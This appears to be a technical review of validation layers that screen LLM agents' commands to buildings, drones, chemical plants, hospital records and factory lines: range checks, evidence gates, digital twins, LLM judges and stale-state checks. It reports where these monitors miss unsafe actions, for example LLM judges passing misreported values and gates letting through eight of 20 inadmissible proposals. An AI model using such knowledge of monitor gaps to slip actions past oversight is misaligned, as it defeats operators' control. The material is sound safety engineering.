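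*ThermoLLM*, which uses a simulated five-zone building, has fewer checks. Each plan from the model covers the next five 15-minute intervals and contains 50 setpoints, but the program applies only the ten for the first interval. *ThermoLLM* requires heating setpoints between 12.0 and 23.25 °C, cooling setpoints between 23.25 and 30.0 °C, and a heating setpoint below the cooling setpoint in every zone. Because the two ranges meet at 23.25 °C, the third rule excludes only one more case, where both setpoints in a zone are exactly 23.25 °C.

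If any value is invalid, the program discards the whole plan and uses its rule-based fallback for that interval, without requesting another plan from the model. This happened in about 0.07% of intervals, or roughly once every two weeks of simulated operation.

The model is very good at producing numbers in the right format and range, but the check may not be strict enough. The rules don't limit step size, so a heating setpoint could jump from 12.0 to 23.25 °C in one interval and still pass. Such a jump is harmless in a simulation, but in a real building it could switch on the heating in all five zones at once.

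### Where the bounds come from

Every check described so far depends on the limits being right. *ThermoLLM* takes its ranges from the simulated building. On real equipment, engineers usually take them from a manufacturer's manual, a design calculation or operators' habits, and any of these can be wrong.

A limit is *wrongly coded* if, for example, the air handler's manual gives a maximum of 24.0 °C and a programmer types 42.0. Even a correctly coded limit of 24.0 °C is *wrongly chosen* if air that warm is too hot for the room. A tester with the manual can find the coding mistake by sending 24.1 °C and checking whether the layer rejects it. Testing against the manual can't reveal a wrongly chosen limit, because the program does exactly what the manual specifies.

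*RVFuzzer* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for drones and other robotic vehicles, calling the two mistakes *range implementation bugs* and *range specification bugs*. The paper is about tuning the flight controller. ArduPilot has 247 adjustable control parameters, many of which an operator can change by radio during a flight. The researchers worried that an attacker who knew of a bad value that the program accepts could crash a drone with one harmless-looking command. An LLM agent that adjusts parameters could send the same command by accident.

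RVFuzzer finds both kinds of mistake because it judges a value by what the vehicle does, and not by the manual. It runs the real control program in a simulator, changes a parameter and measures how well the drone still follows its instructions:

```
deviation(t) = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds,   for s from t to t + w
```

Here `r` is the controller's target state, such as a position or a speed, and `x` is the state the sensors report. The formula averages the gap between them over a period `w`. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program counts the drone as unstable. The program also checks whether the drone is straying from its mission. The simulator can add wind, since some values are dangerous only in certain weather.

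Testing every value would take far too long, so RVFuzzer concentrates on finding the edges of a parameter's safe range. This relies on the assumption that once a parameter is high or low enough to make the drone unstable, moving it further in the same direction will not make the drone stable again. Kim and colleagues found 89 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 87 of them previously unknown. By the time of publication, the developers had confirmed eight and fixed seven.

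### Limits that are right one at a time and wrong together

The shortcut, like any method that gives each parameter its own range, can miss combinations of settings that make a drone unstable even though each value is within its recommended range. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2021) searched for such combinations. They trained a neural network on flight records to predict how the drone would respond, and used an evolutionary search to find the combinations with the worst predicted response. The system flagged 2,319 of 46,500 combinations of 20 ArduPilot parameters, and simulated flights confirmed 2,036 of these as bad. The researchers also reproduced 106 on real drones, which left their routes or crashed.

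They also tested a search like RVFuzzer's, which reported that every value of one parameter from −4.7 to 0 was safe. It had tried −2.5, found the drone stable and skipped all the values nearer to zero, some of which made the drone unstable. A range that appears safe can evidently contain unsafe values. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival tool, but the example is specific enough to be convincing.

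Narrower ranges avoid more of the bad combinations but also exclude good ones. Han and colleagues calculated 143 possible compromises. One of the narrowest covered 28 tested combinations, of which one was bad. A much wider one covered 236, of which 133 were bad. Separate ranges cannot remove this trade-off, because whether one value is acceptable depends on the others.

The air handler would have the same problem if its agent also controlled the fans. Cooling is proportional to the airflow multiplied by the difference between room and supply temperature. In a room at 27 °C, supply air at 16 °C and full airflow give 1.0 × 11 = 11 units of cooling. Supply air at 24 °C and half the airflow might each be acceptable alone, but together they give 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units, about a seventh as much. Limiting the cooling itself would solve this, but the layer needs the room temperature to calculate it.

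ArduPilot's pre-take-off check rejects 564 of the 2,036 bad combinations, but ArduPilot accepts the same settings from an operator once the drone is in the air. The programmers had written a suitable check but applied it to only one of the two routes by which a setting can arrive.

### What later work has added

Researchers have kept finding mistakes of both kinds in ArduPilot and PX4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConTest*, used a mathematical model of the vehicle's stability to guide the search and found 253 input validation bugs, 58 of them new. The developers acknowledged 54. *Mission (Im)Possible* reported its 57 input-handling flaws a year later. These totals can't be read as a trend, because each tool searches for different things and counts them in its own way. But both programs had these bugs even though they are widely used and anyone can inspect their code, so a validation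 layer that one team wrote last month is unlikely to be in better condition.

The most useful addition is a better description of what a correct limit looks like. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, studied the three numbers that tune a standard feedback controller, called P, I and D. Control theory gives a condition for such a controller to be stable. In a simple model with two constants, `a1` and `a2`, that depend on the vehicle, its main part is

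```
(P + a1) × (D + a2) > I
```

The highest safe value of I therefore depends on P and D, so no fixed maximum for I can be right in general. Noise and software details make real drones deviate from the formula, so the researchers use it as a starting point and find the true boundary by simulation. On average, 92.0% of the settings their method rules out are bad, and it misses 15.3% of the bad settings. This is a large improvement on using separate ranges for P, I and D.

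One of their examples shows the effect of a wrongly chosen limit. ArduPilot's documentation allows P from 0.1 to 6, I from 0.02 to 1 and D from 0 to 1. The researchers set P to 0.1, I to 0.8 and D to 0.4, all within those ranges, and ordered a simulated drone to return home and land. It flew home and circled the landing point, but never got close enough for the program to begin the landing.

The boundary between good and bad settings also depends on what the drone is doing. In ArduPilot's "brake" mode, which should stop the drone as quickly as possible, 36,584 of the tested settings were bad, compared with 20,477 in "circle" mode. A check based only on the command has to apply the same limits in both modes, so it will either refuse settings that are fine in one or accept settings that are dangerous in the other.

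## Checks against the state of the plant and the predicted result

A command can name a real target, stay within range, take a small step and still do harm because of the state the plant is in. In *OperAItor*, the simulated chemical plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, for example, liquid from the top of a distillation column collects in a drum, and a controller keeps the amount near a setpoint by drawing off more or less product. Agents may choose any setpoint from 16 to 40 kilomoles. In one scenario, the drum starts to leak ten minutes into the run, and if nobody intervenes, it gets so low by about minute 46 that an interlock stops the plant. When an LLM agent working without a validator lowered the setpoint, the controller drew more liquid out of the leaking drum, and the plant stopped at about minute 23.

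A valid command can also be useless. If the air handler's chilled-water valve is already fully open, lowering the supply-air setpoint by 0.5 °C changes nothing, because the coil is already cooling as much as it can. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical reactor whose cooling has reached its maximum. A check on the temperature setpoint alone would not identify the remedy, which is to feed the reactor more slowly so that it produces less heat.

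To catch either kind of mistake, the validation layer needs information about the plant. It can get this from written rules about the plant's condition, a map of the equipment, a simulation of what would happen next, or a second language model that reviews the proposal.

### Preconditions and evidence rules

Checking a precondition, such as the air handler's limit on room temperature, takes one reading and almost no computing time. Foreseeing each danger is harder. A rule against lowering the drum's setpoint while its level is falling would have prevented the early stop in *OperAItor*, if someone had thought to include it.

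Evidence rules govern what a proposer may cite to justify a command. An LLM can claim that the room is cool and the sensor is healthy without having checked either, so Misra and colleagues base trust in evidence on its source, not on the model's description of it. They apply the same principle to authority. Poor evidence can narrow what an agent may do, but the agent cannot gain authority by claiming that the situation requires bolder action.

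Rules of this kind are good at catching skipped steps, which can't be seen in the command itself. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studied agents that work in simulated hospital records. These agents order drugs and tests rather than move actuators, but they too must check a condition before they act. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, putting one deliberate error in each copy. In 38 copies, the agent placed an order without first looking up the laboratory result the order depended on. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 because the orders and answers were right. A rule-based checker that also examined the steps before each order caught all 38.

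The same checker caught none of the 60 copies in which Ghafouri had replaced a medical code with a different valid one, such as the code for the wrong test, because it had no rule for detecting such substitutions.

### A symbolic model of the plant

A symbolic model records which equipment exists, how the pieces connect and which operating states can follow one another, but it contains no physics. The layer can use it to reject a command that names a nonexistent pump, opens a valve on the wrong pipe or specifies a state that the plant cannot reach from its current one.

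Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, builds the model from piping and instrumentation diagrams, the drawings that show a plant's pipes, valves and sensors. His layer checks whether the named device exists, whether software can operate it, whether the command fits the device's fail state (the position it takes when it loses power, for example), and what lies downstream. It also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario. Schall wrote 43 test proposals, and the layer caught every invalid one. In 50 further runs, LLMs proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the layer stopped every unsafe action that its checks covered.

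That last condition matters because looking up a name in a list seldom fails. A perfect score here therefore mostly shows that the program is correct, and does not show that the list of forbidden actions is complete.

A map of the equipment is more useful if it also records what should be running in each state. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on a simulated mixing plant with a main pump and a bypass pump. When the main pump deteriorated, agents using GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the bypass route required but often switched on the faulty main pump as well. Of their 184 activations, 71 were unnecessary, and five of the ten runs failed. A check on names alone would pass these commands, because the main pump exists and software may operate it. Comparing the commands with the list of equipment for the chosen state reveals the error. The newer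 GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with faults.

Each symbolic check takes very little computation, so the agent can make many attempts. Building the model takes a lot of work, because people must collect the diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits and then review what software extracts from them. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call this the dominant cost of putting such a system into a plant. The *OperAItor* model covers only one reactor and one column, but it contains 680 items and 1,157 relations between them.

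The command that drained the leaking drum would pass these structural tests because the drum exists, its level has a setpoint, and the agent is allowed to change that setpoint.

### Simulating the result first

A digital twin can catch that command. The validator copies the plant's current state into a simulation, applies the command and runs the simulation forward to see whether anything crosses a limit. The simulation needs the current state of every part that matters, a model of how those parts affect each other, and a list of active faults.

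Even a crude simulation would help check commands to the air handler. The server room described earlier is at 26.8 °C and warming by one degree every five minutes. At that rate it will reach 32.8 °C in half an hour, which is reason enough to refuse a command to reduce cooling.

Deciding what counts as a good result is harder, because every available action may end badly in a plant that is already failing, and a validator that required a good outcome would then reject them all. Many designs, including *OperAItor* and *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), therefore compare each action with doing nothing. *Neuro-Agentic Control* finds the worst moment in the forecast for each candidate action and picks the action whose worst moment is least severe. It always includes doing nothing among the candidates, and chooses it if every proposed action would make matters worse.

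A simulation can only select among the proposals it is given. In another of the *From Detection to Action* trials, the cooling valve of a simulated reactor stuck almost closed. Agents using GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, after an average of about two corrections. Agents using GPT-4o-mini did so in only four. In most of the others, the validator correctly rejected every proposal until the agents had used up their five corrections, which left the cooling problem unsolved.

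Running a simulation takes much longer than looking up a rule, so the agent gets fewer attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit each refused command would have broken, by how much and on which actuator, because it then finds a valid command sooner than if it is told only "refused".

The forecast also depends on the model being right. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a twin can test an action only against faults someone has already modelled. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) goes further and argues that a simulated test guarantees nothing until someone has measured the simulator's error against real outcomes. If a twin of the air handler's room is typically wrong by 1 °C after half an hour, a forecast of 26.5 °C does not establish that the room will stay below 27.0 °C.

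### Review by a second language model

Another LLM can review a command without a simulation or a map of the plant. This reviewer, usually called a judge, receives the proposed command, a description of the situation and written criteria. The review takes one more model call and can detect problems that no rule covers, but it can also miss problems that are plainly visible in the text the judge receives.

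Ghafouri gave the correct and faulty hospital runs to six judges, all of them models with downloadable weights and between 8 and 120 billion parameters. The main measure was how much more often a judge flagged a faulty run than its correct original:

```
Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of correct originals flagged)
```

A judge that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. When the judges received only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and scored about 0. With the agent's commands, the responses from the records system and the agent's reasoning, they scored 0.75. Adding the responses to the commands raised the score by 0.39. The agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. A judge in a validation layer should therefore receive readings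 directly from the plant and not rely on the proposer's account of them.

The rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different errors. The judges' majority caught all 60 of the wrong codes that the checker missed, but only 35% of the values that the agent misreported, compared with 70% for the checker. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge had noted that a reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

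Adding more judges helps much less than adding rules. All six judges together scored about 0.85, only slightly more than the best single judge's 0.81, because they tended to make the same mistakes. False alarms are also a problem when faults are rare. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real fault.

A system can also measure how far to trust an LLM's confidence before relying on its opinion. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which an LLM scores several possible next actions. The designers use examples with known answers to set a score threshold, so that the actions above it include the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one action qualifies and otherwise asks for help. This limits the rate of mistakes over many instructions if new instructions resemble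 the examples, but it does not verify any single action.

### The five gates of ADMIT

ADMIT, the method behind *ADMITBench*, combines evidence rules with an optional simulation. The name stands for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions. The agent must submit a record with each command, stating its evidence, the hazard it is addressing, the checks it has made and how to recover if the action goes wrong. The record then passes through up to five gates:

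| Gate | What it checks | For a rise in the air handler's setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and its references are valid | The record names a setpoint that exists |
| T1 | Trusted evidence supports the command | The room reading it cites is in the plant's own log |
| T2 | The record identifies the relevant hazard | It names overheating |
| T3 | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and reversibility | The agent may change this setpoint now and has completed the required steps |
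| T4 | A simulation shows no unacceptable result | The room stays below its limit for 30 minutes |

In *OperAItor*, the software platform builds the log used at T1 from measurements, alarms and pump states. An LLM's diagnosis counts only as a hypothesis and cannot satisfy a requirement for evidence. At T3, a setpoint change requires the agent to confirm that the control loop is in automatic mode and that the measurement has been verified. After a plant stop, T3 blocks all setpoint changes.

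A record that fails any of the five gates is rejected, however well it does at the others. Misra and colleagues give such a record no score, because even a low score would rank it alongside acceptable actions. They also don't use LLMs to judge records at any gate, so that the same record always gets the same verdict under the same rules. This makes the verdicts easier to audit, but it also means that a mistake in the rules will produce the same wrong verdict every time.

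T0 to T3 check only the justification for an action, and T4 is meant to check its physical effect. Without T4, an agent could cite a real drum level, name the right hazard, complete every step and still lower the setpoint of a leaking drum.

T4 compares two 30-minute simulations, one with the proposed action and one without it. For each monitored quantity with an upper limit, it calculates a safety margin:

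```
margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)
```

The margin is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. The pressure in *OperAItor*'s distillation column is normally 1.0 bar, and an interlock stops the plant at 1.35 bar. If the simulation predicts that an action will raise the pressure to 1.21 bar, the margin is (1.35 − 1.21) / (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40.

T4 finds the smallest margin that any quantity reaches during each simulation. It refuses the action if a quantity crosses its limit, or if the action makes the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would. For example, suppose the column would peak at 1.10 bar without the action, with a margin of 0.71, and at 1.21 bar with it, with a margin of 0.40. T4 refuses the action because it lowers the margin by 0.31, even though 1.21 bar is below the limit.

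Comparing only the smallest margin can miss a fall in another margin. Suppose that the reactor, which normally runs at 335.74 K and has a limit of 348 K, will reach 345 K whatever the agent does. Its margin of 0.24 is then the smallest in both simulations. The fall in the column's margin from 0.71 to 0.40 doesn't affect the comparison, so T4 accepts the action it would otherwise have refused. Comparing the margin for each quantity separately would avoid this.

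The rule about crossing a limit can also be too strict. If the plant will stop in 10 minutes without intervention, an action that delays the stop to 25 minutes gives the operators more time to respond. T4 rejects this action because the simulated plant still crosses the limit.

### How the OperAItor experiment worked

Vyas and Mercangöz compared these approaches on the same plant. Their simulated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and the column separates the acetone at about four tonnes an hour. The plant has 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the plant. Five of its pumps have a spare. The simulated chemistry deliberately differs from the real reaction, which takes place in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

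The 20 scenarios use ten faults, such as a failed pump, a partly blocked valve, a leak or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. Without agents, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In those 18, each fault lasts until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent cannot succeed by waiting.

An agent can change setpoints, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate certain auxiliary equipment or do nothing. It can combine up to three commands in one plan and make up to four proposals per decision. Every plan first goes through an executability check, which covers names, formats and ranges much as the air handler's basic checks do. Then one of five configurations applies:

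- No validation, so the first executable plan goes ahead.
- An LLM judge, which is a second call to the model that made the proposal.
- A digital twin, which looks for a plan that restores normal operation within 30 minutes. If it finds none, it can apply the best partial remedy, provided that this is better than doing nothing.
- ADMIT gates T0 to T3, without simulation.
- ADMIT gates T0 to T4, with simulation.

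The experiment used four fairly small models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B) and two schedules. Under protocol v1, the agent could act every five minutes for as long as the plant's monitoring still detected a fault. Under protocol v2, it decided once per fault episode and again only if another pump failed or a new top-priority alarm appeared. Only GPT-5 nano ran under both. The protocols also differ in their methods for diagnosing faults and explaining refusals, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

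This made 500 runs, with one run for each combination of model, protocol, validator and scenario. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets:

| Model and protocol | None | LLM judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, v1 | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, v2 | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
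| Qwen3 8B, v2 | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, v2 | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, v2 | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

The paper also reports dollar savings, but about 90% of the loss without agents comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so those figures mostly reflect the number of stops.

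### What the validators changed

All the agents did better than no agent, even without validation. Validation helped GPT-5 nano most under protocol v1, where repeated decisions gave the agent more chances to do damage. In one scenario, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. The agent without a validator kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint, which upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum eventually ran low and the plant stopped at about minute 237, after the original fault had gone. The agent with an LLM judge did much the same and stopped the plant at about minute 246, but the plant kept running when the digital twin was the validator.

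The twin also prevented the early stop with the leaking drum. It selected a plan that reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, and the drum level held until the leak ended.

The judge, by contrast, approved some plans that preceded a stop and refused others that could have helped. Compared with no validation, GPT-5 nano with the judge had two more stops under v1 and one fewer under v2, while Llama had two more under v2. Each scenario was run only once, so differences of one or two stops could be chance, and the results show no consistent benefit from the judge.

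Llama's improvement from 13 stops to seven with T0–T3 is harder to dismiss, but refusals probably account for little of it. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without validation, but with T0–T3 it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. A gate that only accepts or refuses commands cannot make a model propose one, so the likelier causes are the form that ADMIT makes the agent complete, the feedback after refusals, or the LLM planning step that the ADMIT configurations use. Vyas and Mercangöz credit the whole configuration rather than the gates alone.

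Validation made almost no difference to Mistral, which had seven stops in every configuration, or to Qwen3, which had seven in four configurations and eight with T0–T3. A likely reason is that seven scenarios were very hard for every model, so if a model already handles the other 13, a validator can improve little. Four of the seven involve the loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid, and three involve the leaking drum. In a separate analysis of the condenser cases, no single action tested kept the plant within its limits, though a combination might have.

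The decision times vary more than the stops. With GPT-5 nano under v2, the simulations took 117 of the 147 minutes that the twin configuration spent on decisions. Model fees for all 100 of GPT-5 nano's v2 runs were only $1.58. The delays did not affect the results, because the simulated clock paused during each decision. They would matter in a real plant, because the plant stops 6.9 minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, and Mistral's average decision with the twin took 6.75 minutes.

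### An offline test of the gates

An agent may rarely propose anything dangerous, so stop counts do not show how often a validator wrongly accepts a proposal. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore also tested ADMIT offline with one deliberately inadmissible proposal for each of 20 scenarios. The gates blocked 12 proposals and let the other eight through. T0 stopped four attempts to bypass a protective function, T1 stopped six requests for emergency measures without the required evidence, and T3 stopped two setpoint changes that lacked required steps.

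Twenty prepared proposals are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers do not present the result as one. The result is still a useful contrast to Schall's perfect score, because Schall counted only the kinds of error his checks covered, and a proposer can make errors of any kind.

### What the digital twin was given

At each decision, the digital twin copied the true state of the simulated plant, including every active fault, and its physics matched the plant's exactly. A real digital twin would not have this advantage. T4 used the same simulation.

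Five of the 20 scenarios include the faulty reactor pressure sensor described earlier, but they did not test the twin on false readings because it started from the true pressure. In a real plant, the twin would have to estimate the plant's state from sensor readings, so a sensor error could carry over into the forecast. It would also need to identify the faults, and the fault that *OperAItor*'s rule-based diagnosis ranked first was present in only 14 of the 20 scenarios.

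Even with perfect information, the twin had fewer stops than T0–T3 only for Qwen3, and the difference was one stop. The twin forecast only 30 minutes ahead, while some of the harm took hours to develop. It could also choose only among the plans the model proposed. For Llama, which often proposed nothing useful, accurate forecasts prevented only one stop.

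## When the plant changes between the check and the effect

The validation layer judges a command by the plant's state when it took its readings. A real plant keeps changing while a model or simulation runs and while the approved command waits to be sent. *OperAItor* avoided this problem by pausing the simulated clock during every decision.

In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) describe an assembly line in run mode whose conveyor has stopped while a station waits for work. An LLM planner proposes restarting the conveyor, which is acceptable only in run mode, and the validation layer approves. Before the command arrives, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. Unless the command is checked again, the conveyor starts while the operator is still working on it.

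The layer's record of "run mode" has become *stale state*, information that was true when the layer read it but no longer is. No sensor has failed, and the verdict was correct when the layer issued it. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race because the result depends on whether the change or the command takes effect first.

LLMs make the race worse because they are slow. The planner takes about a second to propose a command, and a person who has to confirm it may take far longer. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied office agents that handle messages, bookings and payments. They judged that 56 of 66 tasks involved reading something and later acting as if it had not changed. Merging pairs of steps so that the model did no thinking in between cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, but an operator can still press pause during the remaining 0.07 seconds.

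Engineers can limit how long a decision stays valid, read the plant's state again just before releasing the command, or leave the last check to the component that holds the authoritative value of that state. For the line's run mode, that component is the controller running the line.

### A time limit on the decision

D'Agati and colleagues built a validation layer called XAIR, short for eXecution-time Action Intent Runtime. Each proposer must state when it made its decision, how long the decision stays valid and which plant conditions it relies on. XAIR then compares the decision's age with the deadline:

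```
accept only if measured age ≤ d − ε
```

Here `d` is the deadline and `ε` is the largest difference the engineers expect between the proposer's clock and the layer's. With a deadline of 5 seconds and a possible clock error of 0.1 seconds, XAIR rejects anything older than 4.9 seconds.

A time limit gets rid of forgotten commands, but it doesn't reliably show whether the plant has changed. The operator may pause the line a millisecond after the decision, and a command that has waited an hour may still be fine. A limit that is too short can also make the layer refuse valid commands, as happened in one XAIR test when the network delay exceeded the permitted age. The air handler similarly requires a room reading at most 60 seconds old, but a frozen sensor that keeps sending fresh timestamps will pass this check indefinitely.

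The *Freshness-Bounded Shield* adjusts the limit to the situation. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate how long an approval will last from how far the plant is from its limit and how fast it has been moving:

```
volatility = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × previous volatility
horizon    = min(longest allowed, margin / volatility)
```

The *margin* is the distance to the limit, and the *latest change* is the size of the last movement in either direction. The shield uses the approval only if the reading behind it is no older than the horizon, rounded down to a whole number of steps; otherwise it applies a fallback. A small minimum volatility prevents division by zero.

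Suppose the air handler's room has been warming steadily by 0.2 °C a minute. At 26.0 °C the margin is 1.0 °C, so an approval lasts 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 minutes. At 26.8 °C it lasts one minute. At 26.95 °C it lasts an estimated 15 seconds, and the fixed 60-second rule allows four times that.

The estimate is a heuristic because it relies on recent temperature changes, and the temperature may suddenly start changing faster. Suppose the room has been drifting by 0.02 °C a minute when the servers' workload doubles, and a minute later the reading is 0.2 °C higher, at 26.8 °C. The new volatility is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038, which gives a horizon of 0.2 / 0.038, or just over five minutes, but at its new rate the room will reach 27.0 °C in one minute. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A guarantee would require knowing the largest change that can occur in one step, and they do not assume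 that anyone knows this.

They tested the shield on five simulated computing systems, including a wireless sensor network and a job dispatcher. They checked whether actions that had been correctly approved were still acceptable eight simulation steps later. Without the shield, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system, compared with 0% to 1.8% with it.

A shield could achieve such figures by refusing nearly everything, so the cost matters as much as the expiry rate. The researchers measured it only on the sensor network, where a higher (less negative) reward is better:

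| Method | Expired approvals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 24.0% | −960 |
| Freshness-Bounded Shield | 0% | −960 |
| Margin only | 0% | −1,050 |
| Fixed deadline | not given | −1,200 |

The shield did well in this test and the fixed deadline did poorly, but the test covered only one system with one delay, and the approvals came from a perfect reference checker. In a separate test on the sensor network, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approvals from four LLM judges were invalid eight steps later, but those figures include both approvals that had expired and ones that were wrong from the start. Nobody has yet run the shield behind an LLM judge.

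Acting faster also has limited benefit in the sensor network. Nearly half of all verdicts, including both approvals and refusals, had changed after one step, and the share was similar after eight.

The shield works for quantities that change gradually, such as temperature, but it would not help with the conveyor. The conveyor is either running or paused, so there is no margin to measure, and an hour without a pause does not predict when the operator will next pause it.

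### Reading the state again

A second check just before release can detect the pause. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a check for cloud infrastructure, where an approved action receives a signed certificate. Before carrying out the action, a separate program called the broker confirms that the certificate is within its validity period and has not been revoked, and that the live state has not drifted too far from the evidence behind the approval.

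The second check is reliable only if it reads current information. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a design with short-lived, single-use approvals and points out that a stored record can match an approval while both are out of date. Factories have this problem because the controller holds the authoritative record of the line's state, while the validation layer usually reads a copy from a database. If the operator's pause has not reached the database, the second check passes even though the line is paused.

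Even with a perfect copy, there is a delay between the last check and the command's release. In XAIR the median delay was 1 to 2 milliseconds on a server and about 4 milliseconds on small embedded boards. XAIR can perform the check and record the approval as one indivisible database operation, called an *atomic commit*. This establishes which changes came before the approval and which came after, so auditors can find the late ones, but it does not shorten the delay.

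### The pause that somebody undid

Suppose the operator pauses the line, clears the jam and resumes while the restart command is waiting. The line is back in run mode at the second check, so the command passes, although the planner made its decision before the interruption. That may be harmless, or the operator may have moved the part that the planner had selected for pickup. A site that requires a new decision after every interruption needs a check that can detect an interruption even after the line has resumed.

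A *version number*, a counter that goes up whenever the state changes, makes this possible. If the layer approves the restart at version 17, the pause raises the counter to 18 and the resumption raises it to 19. The value is "run" at both 17 and 19, but the layer rejects the restart because the version has changed.

D'Agati and colleagues tested this by pausing and resuming the line while commands waited for their second check. Checks that used only current values released all 250 commands, and checks that also compared versions released none of 250. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy program, gave the same results as XAIR both with and without version numbers, so the protection comes from comparing versions rather than from XAIR itself.

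Version checks can block safe operations, because most changes are harmless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared version checks with checks of written conditions on 16 database operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In 1,600 trials, the change did not affect whether the operation was safe. The version check blocked 80% of these operations, while the check of written conditions blocked none. Both stopped every unsafe operation that the written conditions covered.

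This is weaker evidence against versions than it looks, because the benchmark scores an operation by the state at the moment of writing, and so also counts an undone pause as harmless. Whether such a pause is actually harmless depends on the plant, so choosing between the two checks is partly a policy decision.

Version checks also offer some protection against hazards that the written conditions don't cover. Zheng, Long and colleagues added five such hazards, including an approval that expires after the agent has read it. The condition check missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record it monitored and missed the two that changed a different table.

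The software must record the version number itself. When the layer used the number from the LLM's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the number the software had recorded. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, the worst of the three models, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. If a model is shown 17 but writes 18, and a cancelled permission then raises the record to 18, the numbers match and the unsafe write goes through.

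### A check inside the controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC), the standard industrial controller, works in short cycles called *scans*. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. If the PLC keeps the authoritative record of the line's state and makes the last check in the same scan in which it starts the conveyor, there can be no pause between the check and the start.

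XAIR can use the scan in two ways. With what D'Agati and colleagues call a *local interlock*, the controller executes the command only if its own current values satisfy the conditions. Despite its name, this is a precondition placed in the controller and lacks the independence of a protective interlock. With a *version-conditional command*, the command includes a state version number, and the controller executes it only if that number matches its own. For example, it restarts the conveyor only if the line's state is still at version 17.

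The main experiment, published in October 2026, compared both with an *unconditional* command, which the controller simply obeys. A simulated controller held the authoritative copy of the line's state, ran a scan every 10 milliseconds and sent copies of the state to XAIR. The other components ran in separate containers on one server, with a small artificial network delay. The researchers submitted each restart command, then paused the line at the controller after varying delays of up to 200 milliseconds. In a second set of trials, they resumed the line shortly after pausing it. XAIR made its own second check in every case.

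| Command | After a pause: ran on a paused line | After a pause and resumption: ran on a paused line | After a pause and resumption: ran once the line had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Local interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The atomic commit made almost no difference. With it, 569 of 1,100 unconditional commands ran on a paused line, and the local interlock let through 297 of 1,000 commands after a pause had been undone. Across both release methods, the local interlock let through about 29% of commands after an undone pause, and the version-conditional command let through none. Every valid command in the control trials ran.

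The 567 failures do not give a failure rate for real factories, because the researchers chose when to press pause. A pause that reached XAIR before its second check blocked the command, and a pause after the conveyor had started came too late to matter. The dangerous period was between those two points. On the server, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command was submitted. With the parts on two machines joined by Wi-Fi, the dangerous period was 20 to 40 milliseconds after submission, and over a long-distance connection it began at about 160 milliseconds.

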